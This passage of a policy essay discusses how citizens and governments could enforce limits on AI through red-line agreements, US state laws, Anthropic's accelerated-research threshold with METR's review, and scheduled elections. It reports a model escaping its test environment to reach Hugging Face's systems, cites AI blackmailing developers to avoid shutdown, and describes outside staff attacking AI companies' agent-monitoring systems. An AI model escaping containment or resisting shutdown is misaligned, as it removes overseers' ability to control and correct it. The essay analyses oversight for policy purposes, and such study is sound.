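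James Madison, a main designer of the US Constitution, had the same worry. He called written limits "parchment barriers" and predicted that in a rebellion no written ban would stop the government from suspending habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention. He proposed giving power to people whose own interests would lead them to uphold the limits. Levinson thinks this can work, but notes that Madison never explained why opponents would leave those people in power. Levinson suggests that the procedures and institutions through which a country makes decisions become entrenched more easily than bans on particular outcomes.

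Weingast's answer to the puzzle is that rulers obey when they expect citizens to resist together. Madison's answer helps citizens decide what to put in the text. A clause forbidding "loss of human control" would depend on the goodwill of every later majority, but one requiring a human officer in each armed patrol would give thousands of people jobs, a union and a legal power to refuse orders, all of which they would stand to lose if it were repealed. They might also defend the clause to keep their pay long after it had stopped protecting anyone else, but that is probably an acceptable drawback.

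### What the calls for AI red lines contain

Since at least 2025, campaigners and officials have been trying to get international agreement on limits for AI, usually called "red lines". Most of them don't say where the lines should be.

The best-known appeal is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, a policy group, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. It urges governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, along with more than 90 organisations. The campaign deliberately endorses no particular line and leaves the choice to scientists and diplomats, but it offers ten examples. Six concern how people use AI:

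- nuclear command
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass surveillance and social scoring
- AI that passes itself off as human
- harm to children
- superhuman persuasion of large populations

The other four concern what AI systems can do: carry out cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, replicate themselves, and operate so that nobody can shut them down.

The appeal lists mass unemployment among the dangers, but none of its ten examples deals with jobs. None would stop a government from handing its decisions to an AI system, except decisions about nuclear command and lethal weapons. The limits on autonomous weapons, on surveillance and on mass persuasion, which could otherwise distort elections, would help indirectly. Only one example mentions slow, cumulative harm. It is about children, and the campaign asks for continuous monitoring there as well as prohibitions.

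In a speech to the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, urged the countries that host AI companies or belong to their supply chains to unite around "agreed red lines", with independent verification (Türk, 2026, *HRC 63*). He did not list them, although he separately backed a ban on weapons that kill without human involvement. He came closest to a line on AI itself when he said that a system is too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off. By that test, a model had already crossed the line. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed in July that one of its models broke out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

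Governments have been vaguer. On 21 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries, together with the president of the European Commission, declared in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed", but they named no thresholds. On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). Developers made a concrete commitment to have a way of shutting down models within their control, but the declaration doesn't specify when they must use it.

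Two of the appeals do name lines. On 24 September 2026 CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect asked governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves or design their successors. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) had the support of 22 organisations four days later. It leaves governments to set the threshold, which will be difficult. Companies already use AI to help build new models, so the threshold can no longer be "none", and experts will dispute the statement's own standard, "until it can be done safely".

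The statement is mainly about sudden danger, but such a limit could also slow the gradual replacement of people, which would give them longer to act.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres named two lines at the Security Council on 24 November, both about weapons. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported that he wanted only humans to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and that he wanted a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons. For the most advanced AI systems, he asked only for "common baselines".

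Guterres has also come closer than the others to describing a gradual loss of influence. At a summit in Barbados the day before, he spoke of "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", from states to a few companies and individuals (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), but he did not propose a line against it.

| Appeal | Date | Names specific lines? | Lines aimed at gradual loss of influence |
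|---|---|---|---|
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | September 2025 | No, but gives ten examples | None, though three help indirectly |
| Türk at the Human Rights Council | 7 September 2026 | Only a ban on autonomous weapons | None |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 21 September 2026 | No | None |
| Statement on recursive self-improvement | 24 September 2026 | One, with the threshold left open | None, though it could buy time |
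| Paris Declaration | 9 November 2026 | No | None |
| Guterres at the Security Council | 24 November 2026 | Two, both on weapons | None |

### Whether vague agreement leads to specific lines

Supporters see these texts as early steps. The Global Call's organisers describe red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree", because even rivals want to avoid a disaster that crosses borders. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) counted 135 leaders who raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly's main week in 2026, up from three in 2017. The organisers also held six workshops in five countries and report that the same six areas of risk came up independently at each. The same campaign convened all the workshops, so this is weaker evidence of convergence than it sounds. Gradual loss of influence was not among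 the six areas.

Sceptics think governments will agree only on lines that require them to give up nothing. The campaign's own precedents partly support this view. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation in 2021 against using AI for mass surveillance and social scoring. Five years later Türk told the Human Rights Council that digital surveillance was an increasingly powerful tool of repression in several countries, including Angola, Myanmar and Serbia. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons, but neither had shown any wish to give AI that control.

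The arms treaties that the campaign cites are mixed evidence. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons despite the expense, and inspectors verified the destruction. The Mine Ban Treaty shows that smaller countries can agree on a ban without the largest military powers. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which had kept to the ban while it carried little risk, gave notice that they would leave the treaty because they feared a Russian attack.

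Suppose half of all governments would defend a line and half would not. If signing an agreement commits them to nothing, they all sign, and a signature gives no information about who is sincere: the chance is still 50 percent. Now suppose the text is specific enough to constrain signatories, so that 90 percent of the sincere governments sign and only 20 percent of the others do. A government that signs then has about an 82 percent chance of being sincere, and one that refuses has about an 11 percent chance. Only 55 percent of governments sign, but each can judge much better which others would defend the line.

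The sceptics' argument also applies to a line drawn early enough that governments give up almost nothing by agreeing to it, as will often be the case. That is no reason to reject the line, but the first signatures are weak evidence of who will defend it later, so governments would have to renew the promise as it becomes harder to keep. Vague promises are harder to justify. A promise to keep AI "under human control" may always be easy to keep, because each government can decide for itself what the words require.

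The same doubt applies to companies. Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders signed "Pacing the Frontier", a warning that they might be close to automating AI research. Many of them would profit from that research, so their warning carries more weight than one from outsiders. But according to Fortune (2026), they asked Washington to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down later, and did not ask any company to slow down now.

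So far events support the sceptics. When the Global Call was launched, Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* predicted that its backers would struggle to turn words into action. In late November 2026, five weeks before the campaign's deadline, Guterres was still asking countries to begin discussions on a framework for managing AI risks. He wanted them to finish it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), but he leaves office at the end of December. Neither the United States nor China, where most of the leading developers are based, appears among the first signatories of the September call or on the Paris list.

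Two proposals would give an agreement some force without those governments. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, argued in a message to the Barbados summit that companies should have to accept the Paris principles before they can sell in a country's market. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that AI models should be sold only on the condition that the buyer can cut them off in an emergency. Her proposal bears more directly on gradual loss of influence than anything in the table, because it would let a country reverse its decision to rely on a model. Outsiders could check whether a sale meets the condition by reading the contract. But the condition would protect a country only while its hospitals, banks and ministries could still function without the model, so they would need to practise doing so regularly.

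### Whether the public agrees

Most of the people who would have to defend a line in their own countries had no part in these texts. Nobel laureates and foreign ministers can draw attention to a limit, but they can't call a strike. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a Future of Life Institute project about keeping humans in charge of AI, has more promising backers, including a large teachers' union, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America. These groups disagree about much, and several have members who could act together. However, an endorsement by a group's leaders may not reach its members, and a general declaration doesn't specify which act would lead them to strike or protest.

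In the polls about the Anthropic dispute, Democrats and Republicans were closer on the general principle of limits than on the government's conduct in that case. This is a reason to agree on the wording of a line before anyone knows which party will be accused of crossing it. American polls provide little evidence about agreement between countries. A leader's signature is also weak evidence that a country's public agrees, since voters may never have heard of the document.

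Whether people act together depends as much on what they think others believe as on what they believe themselves. Pollsters could ask Democrats whether they would oppose AI-run police and what share of Republicans they think would oppose them. If 52 percent of Republicans objected but Democrats had guessed 20, publishing both numbers would make Democrats more confident of support. If Democrats had guessed 70, the result would discourage them, and campaigners would do better to win over more Republicans before publicising it.

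## Detect a crossing and make sure a response follows

Suppose rival parties have publicly agreed that every armed patrol must include a human officer, and a police force then starts sending machines out alone at night. The agreement can stop this only if someone notices, the news gets out, people believe it, and somebody carries out the agreed response.

If each step works 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, 41 percent of crossings will meet a response. At 70 percent per step, the share falls to 24 percent. In Cason and Mui's version of the game, divide and conquer stops being worthwhile once the chance of a joint challenge exceeds 25 percent, so a drop from 80 to 70 percent per step would make crossing the line worthwhile again.

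Repairing the weakest step usually makes sense. If three steps work 90 percent of the time and one works 30 percent of the time, about 22 percent of crossings get a response. Doubling the weak step's success rate raises that to about 44 percent, while perfecting the other three raises it only to 30 percent.

### Who can act, and what the law gives them

| Step | When an AI company crosses a line | When a government does | Legal support in the United States |
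|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Staff, invited evaluators, auditors | Officials, people affected by a decision | Illinois audits from 2028 |
| Publish | The company, whistleblowers | Courts, journalists | Incident reports in California and, from 2027, New York |
| Believe | Evaluators whom rival camps trust | Courts, public auditors | Penalties in California for misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
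| Respond | Customers, staff, regulators | Voters, unions, legislatures | Fines, but no automatic halt |

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. But the reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the state will publish only anonymised yearly summaries, so officials will learn of an incident long before citizens do.

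New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to file such reports. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation. The law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so that fine is less than 0.2 percent of what they take in each year.

Illinois has the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could find a crossing that nobody reported. But if auditors only compare a company's conduct with its own framework, they will have nothing to object to once the company relaxes it.

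The SAFE AI Act, a proposal in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes it as a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Until then, outsiders mostly see inside AI companies by invitation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists two examples in its *Updates*. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities, so a company may fail to notice a crossing even when it wants to.

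None of these laws was written for a gradual loss of influence. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers events such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. A benefits agency that let an AI system refuse claims would have nothing to report under that definition. The first people to notice would probably be claimants who asked who had decided their case and weren't given a name.

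### A company's line on AI-accelerated research

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research is an unusually well-documented test of the four steps. It is also relevant to the loss of human influence, because the company has warned investors that people may lose the ability to understand and control parts of its research as Claude speeds it up.

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, in September 2023. The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) dates the threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development to October 2024. At the time, Anthropic was still committed to not training or deploying models without adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes that version as a binary trigger under which the company would stop training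 at a certain threshold unless it could be certain the AI would be safe.

This commitment set a threshold and fixed in advance the response to crossing it, but Anthropic had written both and had always reserved the right to revise them.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause regardless of what competitors did. An executive told TIME, as quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the new policy, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that had paused could no longer contribute much to safety research. The ten automating firms faced the same problem, since each would lose by keeping a promise the others broke.

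According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and some concluded that AI companies' safety promises were worthless. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company would not follow in practice, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

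The change removed the strongest part of the response about nine months before anyone declared the threshold met. Anthropic made the change publicly, on a known date, and people objected. But nobody had agreed beforehand on what to do if Anthropic withdrew the pledge, and the objections did not restore it.

### What the threshold now requires

AI can meet the current policy's threshold in two ways. Models could become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or the company could "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate, plausibly in large part because of automated research.

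Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective computing power grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold that year.

The normal rate is harder to establish. Anthropic compares the current pace both with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. In July 2026 it also clarified that AI would not meet the threshold merely by offsetting a slowdown from other causes. The company acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Its reasons for the revisions may be good, but few citizens could tell from the definition whether anyone had crossed the line, and even fewer would expect their neighbours to know.

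Once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for threats, pursue ambitious security research, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish its findings with external review. It promises to delay development in only two situations. One is when it clearly leads every competitor in building a model past the threshold and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The other is when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. It says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases, which leaves the decision to the company.

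Breaking the policy is also not automatically illegal. California law requires developers to follow their published frameworks, but Anthropic addresses that law's requirements in separate documents.

### METR's assessment

METR (2026), an outside evaluator, had already questioned Anthropic's evidence in a review of the company's February risk report. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low but found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no".

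Anthropic said publicly in its August report that AI was speeding up progress by less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

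METR published that review on 5 November together with a broader study. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Scores on Anthropic's main capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

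Observation therefore worked reasonably well, and so did publicity. The Associated Press ran a story the same day, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Belief was the weak step, because much of the evidence was withheld. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the information could accelerate other AI developers.

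This reason is serious because publishing a recipe for faster AI research could spread the danger that the threshold is meant to detect. But the estimate's public range includes values on both sides of the threshold, so readers have to trust METR, which accepts no payment from AI companies but depends on them for access. Readers can at least allow for the redactions, because METR had secured the right to disclose that they existed.

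Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted study, wrote the next day in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, backed a proposal for Congress to subpoena the evidence. A subpoena could let elected representatives of both parties check it without giving it to Anthropic's competitors.

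### How Anthropic announced the crossing

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to tell investors about its risks. On 26 October it warned them that it might notice a significant acceleration only after the fact. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold. It said it based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner, who compared the filings, found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page two days later.

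Counting expected progress lets a company respond earlier than if it waited for benchmark scores, which show how fast research was moving some time ago. But outsiders can check a forecast only if they see it, and Anthropic redacted forecasts for future models. The filing also did not specify which models the company had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

The crossing was also hard to date. A day before the filing, Anthropic had released documentation for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged that the model had not met the threshold. Both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's pace. The difference affects the response, because Anthropic's promises to delay development and its strictest requirement for external review apply to models that cross the threshold.

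### Whether the crossing triggered a response

Anthropic had already started on some of the planned safeguards. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October, ahead of schedule, the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards. After the November determination, Anthropic told investors that it was evaluating the implications and would publish more. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) reported from the earlier filing that Anthropic was considering a change to the policy to keep humans in charge of developing frontier models.

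It announced no pause. A week after the determination, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) still offered 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or roughly $58 billion to $64 billion in total.

Anthropic believes that slowing down has to be a joint decision. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the whole industry to improve AI more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation and described voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read the company's first filing less charitably. He concluded that Anthropic would accept evaluators on its premises but would not slow down on its own, and that its core business plan was to have AI improve AI.

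On 18 November a group of critics released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They complained that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited its February decision to drop the unilateral pledge. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) listed the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark among the signatories. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark chairs, also criticised the company for racing to build self-improving AI. More than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #86* (2026).

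The statement came eight days after Anthropic declared the threshold met, but the crossing may not have prompted it. METR's findings and the approaching share sale had also drawn attention to the company, and the organisers' complaint went back at least to February. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. They could agree that Anthropic was inconsistent while wanting it to respond in opposite ways, and most had no labour or custom to withhold from it. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence that a joint challenge is possible than objections from such different camps usually are.

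Under the earlier policy, as Semafor describes it, meeting the threshold would have required Anthropic to stop training or be certain that its AI was safe. The company might still have revised the policy at that point, but it would have had to do so during a share sale, with METR's report in the news, and critics could have pointed to a broken promise.

### How lines fail

| How the line fails | What outsiders might notice |
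|---|---|
| Its author rewrites it | Revisions that become more frequent as the limit gets closer |
| Human review becomes a signature | Seconds spent per case, and errors that reviewers miss |
| People treat everything short of it as permitted | Results that bunch just below the limit |
| A crossing goes unanswered | Plenty of comment but no penalty, and weaker promises afterwards |
| False alarms tire people | Fewer people respond to each new alarm |

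A line sometimes needs rewriting, because its definition can turn out to measure the wrong thing. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026 and redefined the threshold for automated research in at least two of the later ones. It publishes each new version with a list of changes, which is more than many institutions do, but it may publish on the day the changes take effect. Six months' notice would give people time to object while the old line still applied. Whoever writes a line could also give an outside body a veto over any change that weakens the response.

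### When human review becomes a signature

A rule that requires a human decision can fail even if its wording never changes. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had used a software system to reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the system sped up payment for routine care.

In 2014, job centres in Poland began using an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital-rights group, found that they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases.

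People who rarely correct an algorithm may still be checking it, because the algorithm may usually be right. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a better test, which is whether people depart from the algorithm more often when it is wrong. Staff on a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports to investigate, and a technical fault had made some of the scores wrong. The staff were less likely to follow the system's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. They had other information about each family and the authority to use it.

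Review under less favourable conditions tends to do worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they require, and that the policies can do harm by making faulty algorithms look acceptable. He would require an agency to show that human oversight works before relying on it.

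An agency could produce that evidence by slipping known errors into officials' queues and publishing how many they catch. Anyone who can read the agency's budget could also tell from its staffing if officials had stopped reviewing cases. The benefits agency described earlier, which refuses 200,000 claims a year, needs about 20 full-time officials if each refusal gets ten minutes, but only a third of one official's time if each gets ten seconds.

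Courts can help detect a crossing by looking at who really made a decision. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, even when the lender formally decides. A bright line could likewise treat a signature without real review as a crossing.

### Staying just short of the line

Once a limit is known, people have a reason to stop just before it. In France, many labour regulations begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) found in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* that an unusually large number of firms stay just below that size. These firms obeyed the law. A police force could likewise obey a rule requiring a human officer in every armed patrol while giving unarmed machines the power to detain people.

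Anthropic's August report shows how the same thing can happen to information. The public learned that the acceleration was below a factor of two, while METR had calculated it at 1.97. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. The private report also acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Requiring companies to publish the measurement along with the verdict would make it harder to treat a near miss as reassurance.

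### Unanswered crossings and false alarms

People judge a new line partly by what happened when earlier ones were crossed. Suppose they think a line is equally likely to have serious defenders, who respond to 90 percent of crossings, or defenders making empty promises, who respond to only 10 percent. At first, they put the chance of a response at 50 percent. After one crossing goes unanswered, they lower it to 18 percent, and after two, to 11 percent. In the game, a group should challenge a leader who attacks everyone only if it thinks the chance of support is above 17 percent, so two ignored crossings would be enough to deter it.

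This is a reason to attach a small, certain penalty to a line rather than a large one that nobody expects to be imposed. For example, a government could suspend its contracts with a company for three months after any confirmed crossing. People are more likely to believe that threat than a threat to shut the company down.

Responding to every suspicion would create the opposite problem. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes in the United States killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false, presumably because residents had become less willing to take shelter.

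Crossings are likely to be rare, so even a good monitor may produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a crossing occurs in 2 percent of months, and a monitor detects 90 percent of crossings but raises an alarm in 5 percent of months without one. Only 27 percent of its alarms are real. If a citizen thinks there is an even chance that others will join her, the chance that the alarm is real and others join is about 13 percent, so she should stay at home.

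If a second, independent monitor with the same error rates has to confirm each alarm, 87 percent of confirmed alarms are real, and her chance of joining a worthwhile challenge rises to about 43 percent. The two monitors together miss 19 percent of crossings, up from 10 percent for one. The extra misses are probably worth accepting when the response requires a lot from people, as a strike does. For a less demanding response, such as a request for documents, a single alarm should be enough.

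## Use scheduled checks where no line will hold

A benefits agency might let an AI system decide 10 percent of claims this year, 20 percent next year and nearly all of them within a decade. No single year's increase stands out, and a limit set at any particular percentage would look arbitrary. Citizens could instead set dates in advance for judging the arrangement, whatever has happened by then. Democracies already do this with scheduled elections, which let voters remove a president without first proving that she broke a rule.

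### Why a calendar helps citizens coordinate

The political scientist James Fearon added elections to Weingast's account. In *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon, 2011), he argues that an electoral calendar gives citizens a public signal for rebelling together if a ruler suspends an election or blatantly rigs it. He begins the working-paper version (Fearon, 2006) by asking why citizens would need elections at all. If they can make a ruler hold elections by threatening to rebel, they could presumably use the same threat to make her govern well.

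He answers that citizens see too little of what a ruler does. In his model, she divides a fixed sum between herself and the citizens in every period, and she loses office if enough of them protest. Suppose the sum is 100, there are ten citizens, and everyone has a discount factor of 0.9. If they can all see the whole division and the burden of protesting is small enough, they can make her give them 90, or 9 each. Keeping 10 in every period is worth 100 to her, which is what she would get by taking everything once and losing office, so they cannot make her give more.

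Now suppose each citizen sees only her own share, and nobody notices a protest by one person. The ruler can take one citizen's 9 without risk, and then another's. Fearon shows that in every equilibrium without protests, the citizens get nothing. If an AI system refuses someone's disability payment, she is in a similar position, because she cannot tell how many others it has refused.

An election changes this, even though citizens see no more of the division than before. Each citizen votes against the ruler if she received less than her share, so the count shows everyone how many did. Citizens then need to protest only if the ruler cancels the vote or refuses to leave after losing it. Everyone can see either of those, so citizens can get their 90 again.

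Elections also spare citizens some rebellions. In another version of the model, a single citizen cannot tell bad government from bad luck, which strikes one year in five. Without elections, he can keep the ruler honest only by overthrowing her after every bad year. If each rebellion reduces his payoff by 10, he averages 55.6 a year. With elections, he can tell her to leave instead, and rebel only if she stays. She leaves, so he never has to rebel and averages 57.6.

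A scheduled vote creates a bright line even when the conduct under review has none. People can easily tell whether a government held the election, even if they disagree about whether it has governed badly.

A fixed date also helps when the losses come in small steps. In the earlier example, a leader took 6 from each group in twelve steps, and groups that privately chose when to resist were unlikely to choose the same step. If the law requires a vote after every fourth step, nobody has to guess when the others will act. At the first vote, each group has lost 2 and expects to lose 4 more. It needs to consider challenging the leader only if the leader ignores the result. Challenging would then mean giving up 1 to save 4, which is worthwhile if the group sees more than a 25 percent chance of support. If the first vote came after eight steps, only 2 would be left to save, and the group would need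 to see more than a 50 percent chance.

Term limits work similarly, since everyone knows when a president is due to leave office. Kaufman (2025), in *Backsliding and Democratic Resilience*, finds that conflicts over attempts to evade term limits were pivotal in removing would-be autocrats in Bolivia, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador and Zambia. But Hugo Chávez in Venezuela and Daniel Ortega in Nicaragua set their limits aside and stayed in office. Kaufman concludes that term limits generally fail without a strong opposition and widespread mobilisation.

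Fearon acknowledges that the weak point in his argument is subtle fraud. A government can ban one candidate, frighten one newspaper and pad the count in a few places, so citizens again have to judge small steps. Independent observers can make this harder. Fearon cites a study of Armenia's 2003 presidential election, in which observers went to polling stations more or less at random. In the first round, the incumbent received almost 6 percent less on average where observers were present.

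### Poland in 2023

Law and Justice, a right-wing party, had governed Poland for eight years and weakened the independence of its courts. In the October 2023 election it won more votes than any other party, but only 194 of 460 seats. Three opposition alliances together won 248. Turnout was about 74 percent, a record.

Szczerbiak (2023), in *Why did the opposition win the Polish election*, concludes that the cumulative effect of several crises was decisive, though no single crisis was. The nearest thing to a bright-line violation came in October 2020, when the constitutional tribunal tightened the abortion law. Opponents said that the ruling party controlled the tribunal, which the party denied. Protests spread across the country. The party's support fell from 43 to 34 percent in two months, partly because many people also thought it was handling the pandemic badly, but it governed for three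 more years.

During those years, other people came to want a change for their own reasons. An animal-protection bill had angered farmers, inflation reached a 25-year high and reduced the value of welfare payments, and a scandal over visas for bribes undermined the party's claim to control the borders. A farmer and a student who had marched against the abortion ruling would probably not have joined the same strike, but both could vote against the government on election day.

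They didn't have to choose the same party. Third Way, a centrist alliance, attracted people who were tired of Law and Justice but did not want the former prime minister Donald Tusk back. According to an exit poll that Szczerbiak cites, few voters moved between the government and opposition camps. The opposition won mainly because 64 percent of those who had not voted in 2019 supported it, while 15.5 percent supported Law and Justice.

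Some voters were also defending democracy. The Polish political scientist Radosław Markowski describes the campaign as a departure from normal politics, focused on constitutional principles. Observers from the OSCE, a European security organisation, called the election competitive but said the ruling party had a clear advantage through its influence over state resources and public media.

### Hungary in April 2026

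Hungarians voted out Prime Minister Viktor Orbán on 12 April 2026, after sixteen years in power. *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a summary by the campaign group D-Hub, reports that Tisza, the party of former government insider Péter Magyar, won 141 of the 199 seats and Orbán's Fidesz won 52, on a turnout of 79 percent.

Orbán had designed the electoral system to favour the countryside, where he was strongest. Scheppele (2026), in *How Viktor Orbán Loses*, notes that some rural districts had about 30,000 voters while some urban ones had up to 90,000, and that a party that won enough of the countryside got a far larger share of seats than of votes. When Magyar won there, the same rules gave him the two-thirds majority needed to change the constitution.

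Analysts disagree about what voters were judging. Scheppele calls the election a choice between democracy and autocracy, while Chatham House's *Hungary election* (2026) emphasises economic stagnation, inflation and falling living standards. In January, the polling company Medián (2026) asked people to give, in their own words, their main reason for supporting a party. Among Tisza's supporters, 32 percent wanted a change of government, another 32 percent said they would vote "in the hope of change", and 13 percent expected Tisza to end corruption. In a Medián poll after the election, reported by Daily News Hungary, 49 percent of respondents blamed corruption for Fidesz's defeat and 19 percent blamed living standards.

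The January answers are probably better evidence of motives, because the later poll asked people to explain a result they had already been discussing. They are also very vague. "Change" would be a poor demand for a general strike, since nobody could say when the government had met it, but it is a good reason to vote against an incumbent.

Voters still had to learn that others agreed with them. *How Péter Magyar Defeated Viktor Orbán* (Ésik, 2026) describes rural districts where party bosses had power over jobs and people shared opposition views only with those closest to them. Magyar visited more than 700 towns and villages, and his growing rallies showed people how many of their neighbours wanted him to win. Most of the older opposition parties chose not to run, to avoid splitting the vote.

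Hungary's case involved both gradual erosion and identifiable violations. Eurac Research's *A revolution at the ballot box* traces Magyar's break with Fidesz to 2024, when reports emerged of a presidential pardon in a child-abuse case. Whistleblowers also described abuses by the security services shortly before the vote. The pardon scandal led Magyar to challenge the government, but he needed two years and an election to remove it.

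Scheduled elections had also failed to stop Orbán before. He won in 2014, 2018 and 2022 while he was taking control of the courts and the media, and voters removed him only at the next election.

### Whether to sound the alarm

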